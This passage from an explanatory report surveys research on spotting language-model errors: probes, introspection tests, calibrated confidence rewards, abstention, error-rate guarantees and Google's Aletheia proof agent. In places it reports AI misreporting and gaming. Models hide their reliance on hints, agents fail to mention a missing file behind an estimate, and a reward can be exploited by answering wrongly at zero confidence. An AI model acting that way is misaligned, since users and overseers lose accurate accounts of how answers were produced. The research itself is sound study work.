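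To look for signs of error, researchers often use a probe, a small program trained to predict something from a model's activations. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) used probes on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, as it added three-digit numbers. They recorded its activations at the equals sign, just before it answered. They trained one probe to predict the first digit the model would write and another to predict the correct first digit. In the model's later layers, the better types of probe were right more than 90% of the time on both tasks, even though the model got half of the sums in the data set wrong. A disagreement between the two probes is therefore a sign of an error. Most of the error detectors they built, including some trained to predict errors directly, were more than 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

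Sun and colleagues tested whether the probes were doing the addition themselves. Probes trained on an early layer could read the two original numbers almost perfectly, so if they could add, they should have been able to predict the correct sum from that layer too. They could predict it only from much later layers. The researchers conclude that these layers probably contain partial, noisy information about the correct answer, which the model doesn't fully use.

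The probes also worked on word problems. Probes trained only on bare sums classified steps in longer solutions as right or wrong with more than 80% accuracy. When the researchers had the model redo the steps that a probe flagged, it corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps without making any correct step wrong.

These accuracy figures come from data in which about half the answers were wrong, and a detector's flags would be much less reliable on a model that rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a model does 1,000 sums and gets 20 wrong, and a detector classifies 90% of both right and wrong answers correctly. It flags 18 of the wrong answers, but also 98 of the 980 right ones. Only about one in six flagged answers is wrong, and two wrong answers go unflagged. A calculator would check the sums without mistakes, so probes would be most useful for questions that no simple program can check.

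Computer code is closer to that case, because a program can pass many tests and still be wrong. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, studied six models that write code by repeatedly revising a partly blank draft. They tested how well probes could rank attempts that passed a problem's tests above attempts at the same problem that failed. The best layer of each model gave an AUROC between about 0.68 and 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. In one model, a probe was also somewhat sensitive to very small errors that the researchers introduced, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". It distinguished working programs from broken ones with an AUROC of 0.67 on one set of problems and 0.69 on another.

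But the researchers learned little from probes that they couldn't learn more easily from the probabilities the model assigned to its own output. On the model DiffuCoder, the probe's AUROC was 0.842, while a simple measure of how uncertain the model was about each piece of text gave 0.838. On Qwen2.5-Coder, a more conventional model, the probe did slightly worse than the model's probabilities, at 0.677 against 0.703. The DiffuCoder comparison used only 95 attempts at 19 problems. The researchers also picked the best layer using the same results they reported, which probably inflates the probes' scores.

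Miglani and colleagues then tried to use the signal to improve the code. They pushed DiffuCoder's activations in the direction the probe associated with passing programs, and its success rate fell from 43.3% to 38.8%. Pushing in the opposite direction lowered it to 29.8%. They suggest that a general sign of failure may be too crude to repair a program, since one bug might need a different loop condition and another a different algorithm. The signal could still warn readers that a program may fail. However, with an AUROC of around 0.7 or 0.8, it is another confidence score that has the same weaknesses as such scores on factual questions, and it doesn't reliably separate exact answers from approximate ones.

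### Asking the model about itself

If a model has an internal sign of error, the next step is for the model to report it. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with words instead of numbers in *Knowing Without Naming*. They gave six models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families 2,406 definitions in English and Chinese and asked for the word each described. The models often failed to produce words that they could recognize. When asked to name the belief that countries should act without consulting others, the largest Qwen model answered "isolationism" all 21 times. But it chose "unilateralism" when that was one of four options, and it produced the word in all 20 attempts when told that it began with "u".

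Before each attempt, the models rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that they could pick out the right word from four options. These ratings were no better than chance at predicting whether the model would name the word. A version of the question designed to make the models use the whole scale gave AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.59. Signals that the researchers calculated from the models did better, at 0.52 to 0.84.

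| Signal | How the researchers obtained it | Available before the model answers? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rating | The model gave a number from 0 to 100 | Yes | Chance |
| Probability of "Yes" | They asked whether it could pick out the word and read the probability of "Yes" | Yes | Above chance |
| Probe | They trained a classifier on its activations | Yes | Above chance |
| Variation | They compared 20 of its answers | No | Better than the probe |
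| Probability that the answer is true | They had the model assess its own answer and read the probability | No | Better than the probe |

The first two rows are the most telling comparison because they concern the same question. The probability the model assigned to "Yes" contained some information about its chances of success, but the number it wrote down did not. The question was about recognizing a word, while the test was about producing it. That mismatch could explain the stated rating's poor result, but the probability of "Yes" beat chance despite the same mismatch.

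The better signals may reflect how hard a word is for models in general, rather than a model's knowledge of itself. Xia and colleagues predicted a model's failures more accurately from how often the other five models failed on the same word than from any probe. The results also don't carry over directly to arithmetic. The researchers gave similar hints for 300 questions that were not about vocabulary, and these hints produced the right answer only 2% of the time.

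The models could also reply that they felt they knew the word but couldn't recall it, as people do when a word is on the tip of their tongue. In a wider test of 14 models on the 1,503 English definitions, one model gave this reply 4 times and another 1,468 times. The number of words that each model could recognize but not produce varied much less, from 132 to 521. Asking again straight after a failed attempt made some models give the reply far more often, but no more accurately. How often a model reports a difficulty seems to depend mainly on its family and how people ask.

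Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, ran a more direct test of whether models can report on their own workings. He altered the internal activity of eight fairly small models and asked them whether anything had changed, mixing in runs where he had altered nothing. Their answers had an AUROC of 0.5007, almost exactly chance. In two of the models, however, the activations did contain the information, since a simple probe on them detected the alterations with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. One model gave the same answer every time but stated lower confidence in it after an alteration, and that stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.647.

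Larger models may do somewhat better. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 had to detect activity that the experimenter had added to represent a particular idea, such as text in capital letters. When the added activity had the right strength and was in the right place, they noticed it and named the idea about 20% of the time. A reader could not rely on a warning that appears one time in five under the best conditions. The task is also artificial, and success at it doesn't show that a model can tell a remembered figure from a calculated one.

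Lindsey sets out several conditions for a genuine report of this kind, which help show what was wrong with Haiku's explanation of its sum. The report must be accurate, and Haiku's was not. It must also depend on what happened, so that a different process would have led to a different report. If Anthropic trained Haiku always to reply, "I estimated the size and worked out the last digit," the reply would be accurate for 36 + 59 but no more informative than the story about carrying, because Haiku would give it however it had added. Finally, the model must not be able to infer the report from its own visible output. Anybody who sees "36 + 59 = 95" can explain it by the school method without knowing how Haiku did it.

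### Training models to report how they answer

Training can make such reports more accurate. In Ferrara's test, one model trained to report alterations correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, although it had not seen those specific alterations before. Developers also train models to state their confidence or decline to answer, but a model can learn when it is likely to be right without learning how it got the answer.

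Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, came closer to the question of what an answer is based on. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions ending with a line such as "Hint: B", then ran each question again without the hint. If the answer changed, the model had relied on the hint. They trained a copy of the model to predict whether the answer would change. In a separate experiment, another copy had to predict how altering the model's internal activity would affect its completion of a factual sentence. The table gives the share of fully correct predictions.

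| Model making the predictions about Qwen3-8B | Removing the hint | Altering internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after the same training | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, without training | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Before training, the model predicted that removing the hint would change its answer only 8.6% of the time, but removing it changed the answer in about half of the cases. The model almost never acknowledged relying on a hint. Training fixed most of this. The trained copy of Qwen also predicted Qwen's behavior better than a trained Llama model of similar size did, which suggests that a model has some advantage in describing itself. These predictions were not strictly self-reports, because the copy that made them had extra training that the model it described did not.

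A developer might use the same approach to train a model to report where its figures come from. For example, they could remove a document from the prompt, see whether a figure in the answer changes, and train the model to label the figure accordingly. Li and colleagues did not try this. Their trained model was still wrong about the hint roughly one time in six, so a label produced this way would also be an estimate. The developer would also need an independent way to find each figure's true source to create the training examples. For figures from a calculator or search tool, the software's record of each call already provides this. Training would add most where no such record exists, as when a model either remembers a figure or makes it up, but the true source is hardest to establish in those cases. Li and colleagues advise checking such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes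 are high.

### Leaving out a problem that the model has met

In all the studies of introspection, researchers asked the model a question. In ordinary use, few people ask how a chatbot got each figure, so a warning is useful only if the model gives it unprompted. Recent models don't always volunteer problems, even those they could report without insight into their own workings. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's tests of good behavior. But in two tests, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

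An omission like this could easily make an estimate look exact. If an employee asks an AI agent for last quarter's sales and the agent can't find the file, it might estimate the number from earlier quarters. That could be reasonable, as long as the agent mentions it. An employee who receives only the number will probably assume it came from the file.

Adding instructions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. This suggests that the models were often able to report the obstacle and only needed to be told to. These omissions are much easier to fix than Haiku's mistaken account of its addition, since Haiku was asked for an explanation and gave a wrong one. A missing file also leaves an error message in the agent's log, so ordinary software could attach a warning to the result whether or not the model mentions the problem.

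## Training models to withhold unreliable answers

A model that can't explain how it got an answer may still be able to withhold the answers it is likely to get wrong. If it withheld enough of them, readers could rely on the rest without a mark on each one. Researchers call this approach selective prediction. C. K. Chow analyzed the tradeoff between errors and rejected cases in 1970, and Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener formalized the approach in 2010.

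### Coverage and selective risk

A selective system has an answering model f, which produces an answer f(x) to each question x, and a selector g, which determines whether the system shows that answer. The system shows the answer if g(x) = 1 and abstains if g(x) = 0. Most selectors show the answer only if a confidence score reaches a threshold.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) describes the performance of such a system by its coverage and selective risk. Coverage is the probability that g(x) = 1, or in practice the share of questions the system answers. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

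Suppose a system produces ten answers with these scores:

| Score | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

If the system shows every answer, coverage is 100% and selective risk is 30%. With a threshold of 0.70, it shows seven answers, one of them wrong, so coverage is 70% and selective risk is 14%. With a threshold of 0.90, it shows four answers, all of them right. Coverage is then 40% and selective risk is zero, but the system has withheld three right answers along with the three wrong ones.

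A selective system depends on discrimination, so its scores don't have to be calibrated. If someone halved every score and both thresholds, the system would show exactly the same answers, because only the order matters.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Most tests of language models give them no reason to abstain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

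Some of these errors begin in a model's early training, when it learns to imitate a large body of text. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but developers judge their models by tests that discourage this. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, a model that guesses when unsure will score higher than one with the same knowledge that answers "I don't know", because some of the guesses will be right. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they looked at use this kind of grading.

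They propose a different scoring rule. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs T/(1 − T) points, where T is the confidence that the test requires. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × T/(1 − T).

Answering is better than withholding an answer if the expected score is more than zero. Multiplying by 1 − T gives p(1 − T) > (1 − p)T, which simplifies to p > T. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence is above T.

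| Required confidence T | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 80% confidence | Expected score at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 99 | −19.00 | −4.00 |

(The paper gives a penalty of 2 for T = 0.75, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would pay above 67%.)

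The rule rewards models that can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. The two perfectly calibrated models from the discussion of calibration each get 800 of 1,000 questions right. One states 80% confidence every time, so at T = 0.9 it should abstain on every question, and it scores zero. The other has 95% confidence in 800 of its answers and gets 760 of those right. It answers only those 800 questions and scores 760 − 40 × 9 = 400 points.

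A score can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. In *The ACUTE Protocol*, Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) describe an estimator that gives 0.75 to every right answer and 0.25 to every wrong one. Somebody who accepts answers scored above 0.5 will never make a mistake, but somebody who needs 0.9 will reject every answer, including the right ones. Subramani and colleagues therefore judge a confidence score by the decisions it leads to at a given level of risk. Their threshold for trusting an answer matches Kalai and colleagues' rule. If trusting a right answer gains 1 and trusting a wrong one loses 9, the threshold is 9/(1 + 9), or 0.9.

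Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the confidence threshold T in the instructions. A single model can then adjust its answers and do well at every level. If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, a cautious model may do better under one penalty and a model that answers more often may do better under another, so neither can be called best. Stating T also lets testers check whether a model becomes more selective as T rises, without asking it for a probability.

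The rule has two limitations as a way to obtain exact answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores the size of an error. For 48,273 × 6,917, the near miss 333,914,341 would receive the same penalty as an answer of 12. The rule also can't restrict a model to answers it is certain of, because with any finite penalty, a guess is worth making at some confidence below 100%. The penalty grows without limit as T approaches 1, and at T = 1 the formula divides by zero.

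### Rewarding calibrated confidence

A developer can put a similar incentive into training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and a program rewards the good ones, which makes similar answers more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it encourages guessing for the same reason most tests do.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give both an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. They took the usual reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and subtracted the square of the difference between it and q. The total reward is therefore 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. At 10% confidence, the reward for a wrong answer is only −0.01.

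If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of success. The remaining term, p², is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The model therefore can't gain by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, because the reward for that is zero. Damani and colleagues warn that methods that reward calibration alone can encourage this trick. A common alternative, a logarithmic penalty, can encourage it even when combined with a reward for being right. For an answer with an even chance of being right, the best expected reward is then about −0.19, which is lower than the zero reward for a deliberate error with zero confidence.

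They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, on 20,000 questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. For a third of these they removed one of the two relevant paragraphs, and for another third both, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Training | Similar questions: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Unfamiliar questions: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
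|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward almost eliminated calibration error on questions similar to those in training, but lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar questions, it cut the error by more than half compared with ordinary training, but stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average. Damani and colleagues say that calibration error on unfamiliar tasks is often still high. The model also sometimes had high confidence in several answers that couldn't all be right.

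Most of the improvement came from the reward. Instructing the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on similar questions only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The gains in discrimination were smaller. On similar questions, the ordinarily trained model's word probabilities were badly calibrated but had a slightly better AUROC than the new method (0.72 against 0.69). Those unadjusted probabilities would have been at least as useful for a system that withholds its least certain answers.

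### Trained abstention against a simple threshold

Developers can also train a model to answer "I don't know" itself, without a separate score or threshold. It is hard to tell whether this works better, because a model can reduce its errors just by answering less. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing what to answer, since the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was surest of.

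Zhang and colleagues therefore compared methods at equal coverage. If a trained model answered 70% of the questions, they set the rival system's threshold so that it also answered 70%. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions, and gave the models no access to documents.

One of the training methods, TruthRL, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule with T = 0.5. TruthRL did better than withholding answers when the original model's score fell below a threshold. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues distinguished between reducing errors by answering correctly where the original model was wrong and reducing them by withholding answers that would have been wrong.

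TruthRL chose which questions to decline about as well as a threshold on how much the meaning of the model's answers varied over repeated attempts. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the original model would have answered 84.3% incorrectly, compared with 84.6% for that threshold and only 59.5% for a threshold on the model's plain word probabilities. TruthRL's advantage was that its training had also improved the model's ability to answer questions correctly.

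This suggested a simpler method, in which a developer trains the model only for accuracy and then applies a threshold to its answers. The table shows the average selective risk in each comparison. The threshold systems here get their scores from a probe.

| Abstention training | Its selective risk | Original model with a threshold | Model trained for accuracy, with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
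| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The recipe's lead over TruthRL is small and depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with three rewards for abstaining, and the recipe had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons. Almost all of its advantage came from Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering. On the other two models, the recipe was slightly worse than TruthRL on average.

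A clearer advantage of the threshold is that it is easy to adjust. In theory, developers can also adjust TruthRL by changing the reward for abstaining. With a reward of 0.5, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 75%, and with a reward of −0.5, when it is above 25%. But retraining with these rewards barely changed how often the models answered. On one set of questions about less familiar subjects, Qwen2.5-7B answered 23.2% with a reward of 0.5 and 19.5% with a reward of −0.5, although the lower reward should have made it answer more often. A developer who needs a lower error rate can raise a threshold in seconds, but can't count on retraining to have the intended effect.

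None of these systems produces answers that a reader could treat as exact. Even with the better methods, between a fifth and a quarter of the answers shown were wrong on average. These were small models answering from memory. Stronger models would make fewer errors, but the reader would still have no way to tell which answers were wrong.

A system can decide to withhold an answer while the model is still working on it. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, trained a probe to estimate, as a model writes a solution, the chance that its final answer will be right. The developer sets the value of an abstention relative to a right answer. If an abstention is worth 0.3 times as much as a right answer, the system stops and abstains as soon as the estimated chance of success falls below 30%. This saves computing time, but it can cut off a solution that the model would have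 corrected.

On difficult mathematics problems, the version of Qwen2.5 trained to withhold unreliable answers was right 43% of the time when it answered everything. When it abstained on 90% of problems, it got 91% of the rest right, compared with 75% for the best rival method. For Phi-3, a weaker model, accuracy rose from 16% to 64%.

### Asking a model to check its own answer

A simple way to get a confidence score is to show a model its own answer and ask whether the answer is correct. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) did this with five small models, using the probability each model gave to "True" as the score. The models answered questions from two multiple-choice tests: ARC-Challenge, which consists of science exam questions that require reasoning, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions.

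Phalod compared this self-check with two scores that need no extra question, because they come from the probabilities the model gives to the words of each option. One score averages these probabilities and the other adds them up. The table shows the AUROC of each score.

| Model and test | Average over words | Self-check | Sum over words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 |
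| Qwen-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, ARC-Challenge | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, TruthfulQA | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |

With a 10% error rate allowed, Qwen-7B could answer 46% of the science questions using the self-check, compared with 33% using the sum and 1% using the average. On TruthfulQA, the self-check's advantage over the average was much smaller, and it did worse than the sum. At the same error rate, Qwen-7B could answer 0.3% of the questions using the self-check and 12% using the sum.

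The check was counterproductive for some models. TinyLlama's AUROC of 0.363 on TruthfulQA is well below chance, so its confidence tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The prompt's wording also affected AUROC. A smaller Qwen model scored 0.620 on TruthfulQA when the prompt presented the task as an audit and 0.548 with the default wording.

Phalod suggests that a model may detect shaky reasoning but miss a fluent falsehood. That would explain the results, since a model that has learned a popular myth will probably judge it correct when asked again. But the two tests differ in several ways, and Phalod presents this explanation as an interpretation that the experiment doesn't establish. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that a self-check that works on one kind of question will work on another.

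### What a calibration set can guarantee

These scores all rank answers, but none guarantees an error rate. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a way to add such a guarantee. The developer sets aside questions with known answers, called a calibration set, and has the system answer all of them. For each possible score threshold, a program counts how many answers the system would show and how many of those are wrong.

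The observed error rate could be low by luck, so the program calculates an upper limit on the true rate. At 95% confidence, this limit is the highest error rate that would still produce so few errors at least 5% of the time. The program then chooses the threshold that lets through the most answers while keeping this limit below the developer's target. If no threshold qualifies, it reports that the target can't be met.

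The calculation is easiest when the system makes no errors on the calibration set. If the true error rate is r, the chance that n independent answers are all correct is (1 − r)ⁿ. To certify an error rate of at most r with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%. For r = 1%, that takes 299 answers, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

| Error rate to certify | Accepted answers needed, with none wrong |
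|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |
| Zero | No number is enough |

No finite sample can prove that an error rate is zero, because a small enough nonzero rate would also fit the results. A system that fails once in a million answers has a 99.7% chance of giving 2,995 correct answers in a row. The four right answers in the ten-answer example gave a selective risk of zero, but a sample that small is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate of up to 53%.

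In practice the requirements are higher. A single error raises the number of answers needed to certify a 1% error rate from 299 to 473. The table also assumes that the developer chose one threshold in advance. A developer who tries 100 thresholds is more likely to find one that looks good by luck, and the correction that the method's main theorem requires raises the number to 757. These figures count only the answers that the system shows, so with a coverage of 40%, the developer would need about 750 test questions to obtain 299 shown answers.

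Even a sound guarantee about the error rate doesn't guarantee any particular answer. For example, the five-column carries that Quirke and colleagues studied occur in only 0.002% of sums. A network that failed on every one of those sums would have a 94% chance of passing a test of 2,995 random sums. A certificate that it is wrong less than 0.1% of the time would be true, but it would still get 55,555 + 44,445 wrong every time. Someone who asked for that sum would have no way to tell from the certificate that the answer was wrong.

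Dong and Shinnou tested their method on seven models, with target error rates from 5% to 25%. Their experiments used a less strict correction than the theorem does. On a set of trivia questions, Qwen2.5-14B was wrong 8.8% of the time when it answered everything. With a target of 5%, it showed 62% of its answers, and 4.0% of those were wrong. For Vicuna-7B, an older and weaker model, the method found no suitable threshold in 99 of 100 attempts. Reporting failure is useful because the developer then knows that the model and its confidence score aren't good enough for the target.

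A guarantee also depends on what counts as a right answer. For the trivia questions, Dong and Shinnou accepted an answer if its sentence similarity to the reference answer was at least 0.6, so the certified error rate can count an approximate match as correct. A guarantee for dates or quotations would need a grader that accepts only exact matches, and fewer answers would probably pass.

### When new questions differ from the calibration set

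The guarantee holds only if future questions come from the same mixture as the calibration set. Salem and colleagues tested the effect of changing the mixture, using small models and an error budget of 10%. They calibrated a threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, then applied it to a set in which half the questions were hard and only 17% were easy. Qwen3-4B exceeded the error budget in 47% of trials, and Llama-3.1-8B exceeded it in 32%. When the mixture stayed the same, they exceeded it in 11% and 9% of trials, respectively.

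The threshold failed because it was too strict for easy questions and too lenient for hard ones, errors that roughly balanced out in the original mixture. Salem and colleagues had defined "hard" by the model's own confidence, so they checked whether that definition had caused the result. When they used another model to define it, Qwen3-4B still exceeded the budget in 31% of trials.

Changing the instructions had an even larger effect. Salem and colleagues calibrated Qwen3-4B with one prompt, then switched to a prompt that asked it to reason step by step. The model's error rate rose to 20.3%, twice the allowed rate, although the questions were similar. Recalibrating the threshold with the new prompt cut the error rate to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. Many companies revise their prompts often, and each revision could invalidate the guarantee without anyone noticing.

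When the mixture of questions changed, separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions kept every trial within budget for Qwen and Llama. Salem and colleagues designed a method that guarantees the error rate in every group at once, but it reduced Qwen's coverage from 85% to 48% on the original mixture. Developers must also know in advance which groups matter and have enough calibration questions for each. In one experiment, 25 questions from a new subject were too few to set any threshold, since certifying 10% takes at least 29 (see the table above).

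Mistakes in the answer key make these systems more cautious. When Salem and colleagues deliberately mislabeled 10% of the calibration answers, Qwen's coverage fell from 85% to 9%. Withholding too many answers is safer than showing too many wrong ones, but it makes the system almost useless.

A calculator's multiplication doesn't become less accurate when people ask about larger numbers within its range or word their questions differently. So when a program can calculate a figure, the calculation is a better basis for labeling it "exact" than a model's low error rate on past questions.

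### Training a model to label its answers

Abstention leaves the answers a model does give unmarked. Training the model to label each answer as exact or approximate, or to state how it got the answer, would be more direct, but none of the training methods above does this. The self-assessment training by Yang and colleagues comes closest, because it teaches a model to write one of two labels, SELF-SOLVE or DELEGATE, before it tries a question.

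Those labels describe ability by a fairly generous standard. To create them, Yang and colleagues had the original model attempt each question five times. They labeled a mathematics question SELF-SOLVE if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were. A mathematics question therefore gets the SELF-SOLVE label even if the model solved it only once, in which case the answer it gives a user will usually be wrong.

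When the researchers taught six models to imitate the correct labels directly, the models kept on average only 34% of their original problem-solving performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Rewarding the models for correct decisions, after they had written out their reasons, preserved essentially all of that performance. Teaching models other labels by direct imitation may carry the same risk.

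The choice of reward would also determine what an "exact" label meant. Suppose a developer gives a model 1 point for an answer marked "exact" if every digit is right, subtracts 9 points if any digit is wrong, and gives 0 points for an unmarked answer. By Kalai and colleagues' rule, the model should use the mark whenever it is more than 90% confident that every digit is right. It would then mark remembered and estimated figures as exact along with calculated ones if it was confident enough in them, so the label would be a rough measure of its confidence.

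To reward a model for accurately reporting how it reached an answer, the developer would have to check each answer's label against the system's log. A guess labeled "calculated" would then lose points even if every digit was right.

Such a label would also have to work outside the training examples. Yang and colleagues found that their labels carried over to some new subjects, but the confidence training by Damani and colleagues was much less reliable on unfamiliar questions. A model trained to label its arithmetic might reliably label answers to multiplication problems but omit the label from an estimated sales figure in a business report.

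## Google's Aletheia, a proof-writing agent that can report "No solution found"

Selective answering is especially useful in mathematics, because a proof is an exact answer that takes an expert a long time to check. One false step can leave a theorem unproved, however good the rest of the argument looks. Google DeepMind built Aletheia, an AI agent for mathematical research, to withhold a proof unless it passes an internal check. In a public test in February 2026, Aletheia offered proofs for six of ten problems, and a majority of the experts consulted on each proof judged it correct.

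### The First Proof problems

Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published the test, *First Proof*, which consists of ten questions from their own research. Most are lemmas, which are smaller results used to prove larger ones. They had answered each question with a proof of about five pages or less but had not put the proofs online, so an AI system couldn't look them up. They released the questions on 5 February and the answers on 13 February.

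Anyone could take part with any system. The organizers didn't grade the entries and called the round an experiment, not a benchmark. An AI had to produce its proof without mathematical ideas from a person, and the proof had to meet "the levels of rigor and scholarship prevailing in the mathematics literature". This standard leaves room for judgment because published proofs often skip steps that experts can fill in.

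### Where Aletheia withholds a proof

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with three parts, all of which use Google's Gemini model. A Generator writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, a Verifier looks for flaws, and a Reviser tries to repair them. The cycle continues until the Verifier approves a proof or the agent reaches a preset limit on attempts.

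The researchers separated checking from writing because they had found that a model can notice flaws it missed earlier if it reviews its finished answer without the reasoning that led to it. They suggest that the model may miss these flaws at first because training encourages it to bluff, or because a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong conclusion look well supported.

The Verifier is a language model reading prose, so it may miss the same errors as the Generator. Repeated attempts help the agent solve hard problems, but they also raise the chance that it accepts a flawed proof. Suppose the Verifier wrongly approves 10% of flawed proofs, and the Generator can't solve a problem. A single attempt has a 10% chance of being approved. Over ten attempts, the chance that at least one is approved is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, if the Verifier's mistakes are independent.

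For First Proof, Google added a final review in which Gemini 3 Deep Think acted as a journal reviewer and labeled each proof correct, fixable or wrong (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026, *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*). The system could end without a solution if it reported "No solution found", ran out of time, or had its proof rejected at the final review, as happened with one attempt at Problem 3.

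The "fixable" label was only an instruction for the model to write a complete, corrected proof, though it could have been useful to readers too. The prompt didn't require the model to mark the repaired parts. Two proofs went through this step, and experts accepted one and found a critical flaw in the other. The prompt reserved the label "correct" for flawless, completely rigorous proofs. Ten proofs received it, and experts accepted eight, one by a split vote.

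### Six problems and two agents

Google ran two versions of Aletheia, A and B, based on different Gemini models. The researchers pasted in the problems unchanged and gave no help with the mathematics. They then asked mathematicians, some partly affiliated with Google, to judge the proofs.

| Problem | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 9 and 10 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
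| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 1, 3, 4 and 6 | No proof offered | No proof offered |

The six-out-of-six result counts only the preferred proof for each problem, which the researchers chose using their own expertise. A user without that expertise would have done worse. Experts rejected two of agent A's six proofs and one of agent B's.

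Agent A's mistake on Problem 7 was hard to spot. Its argument used the Euler characteristic, which for a solid with flat faces is the number of corners minus edges plus faces. This number is even for a shape with finitely many pieces if a symmetry swaps the pieces in pairs and leaves none in place. It can be odd for an infinite shape, and agent A had not ruled out that case. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a study of AI proof checking, calls the error "highly concealed" and reports that GPT-5.4 has difficulty formulating a precise disproof. To test whether their checker could find the error, the researchers cut the proof down to its first argument and added an assumption whose absence might have distracted the checker.

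On Problem 8, the seven experts essentially agreed about the mathematics. None reported an error in agent B's argument, but most found parts of it vague. Feng and colleagues had defined "correct" as publishable after minor revisions, and the experts disagreed about how much missing detail counts as minor. In practice, experts tolerate some gaps in a proof written in prose, but to different degrees.

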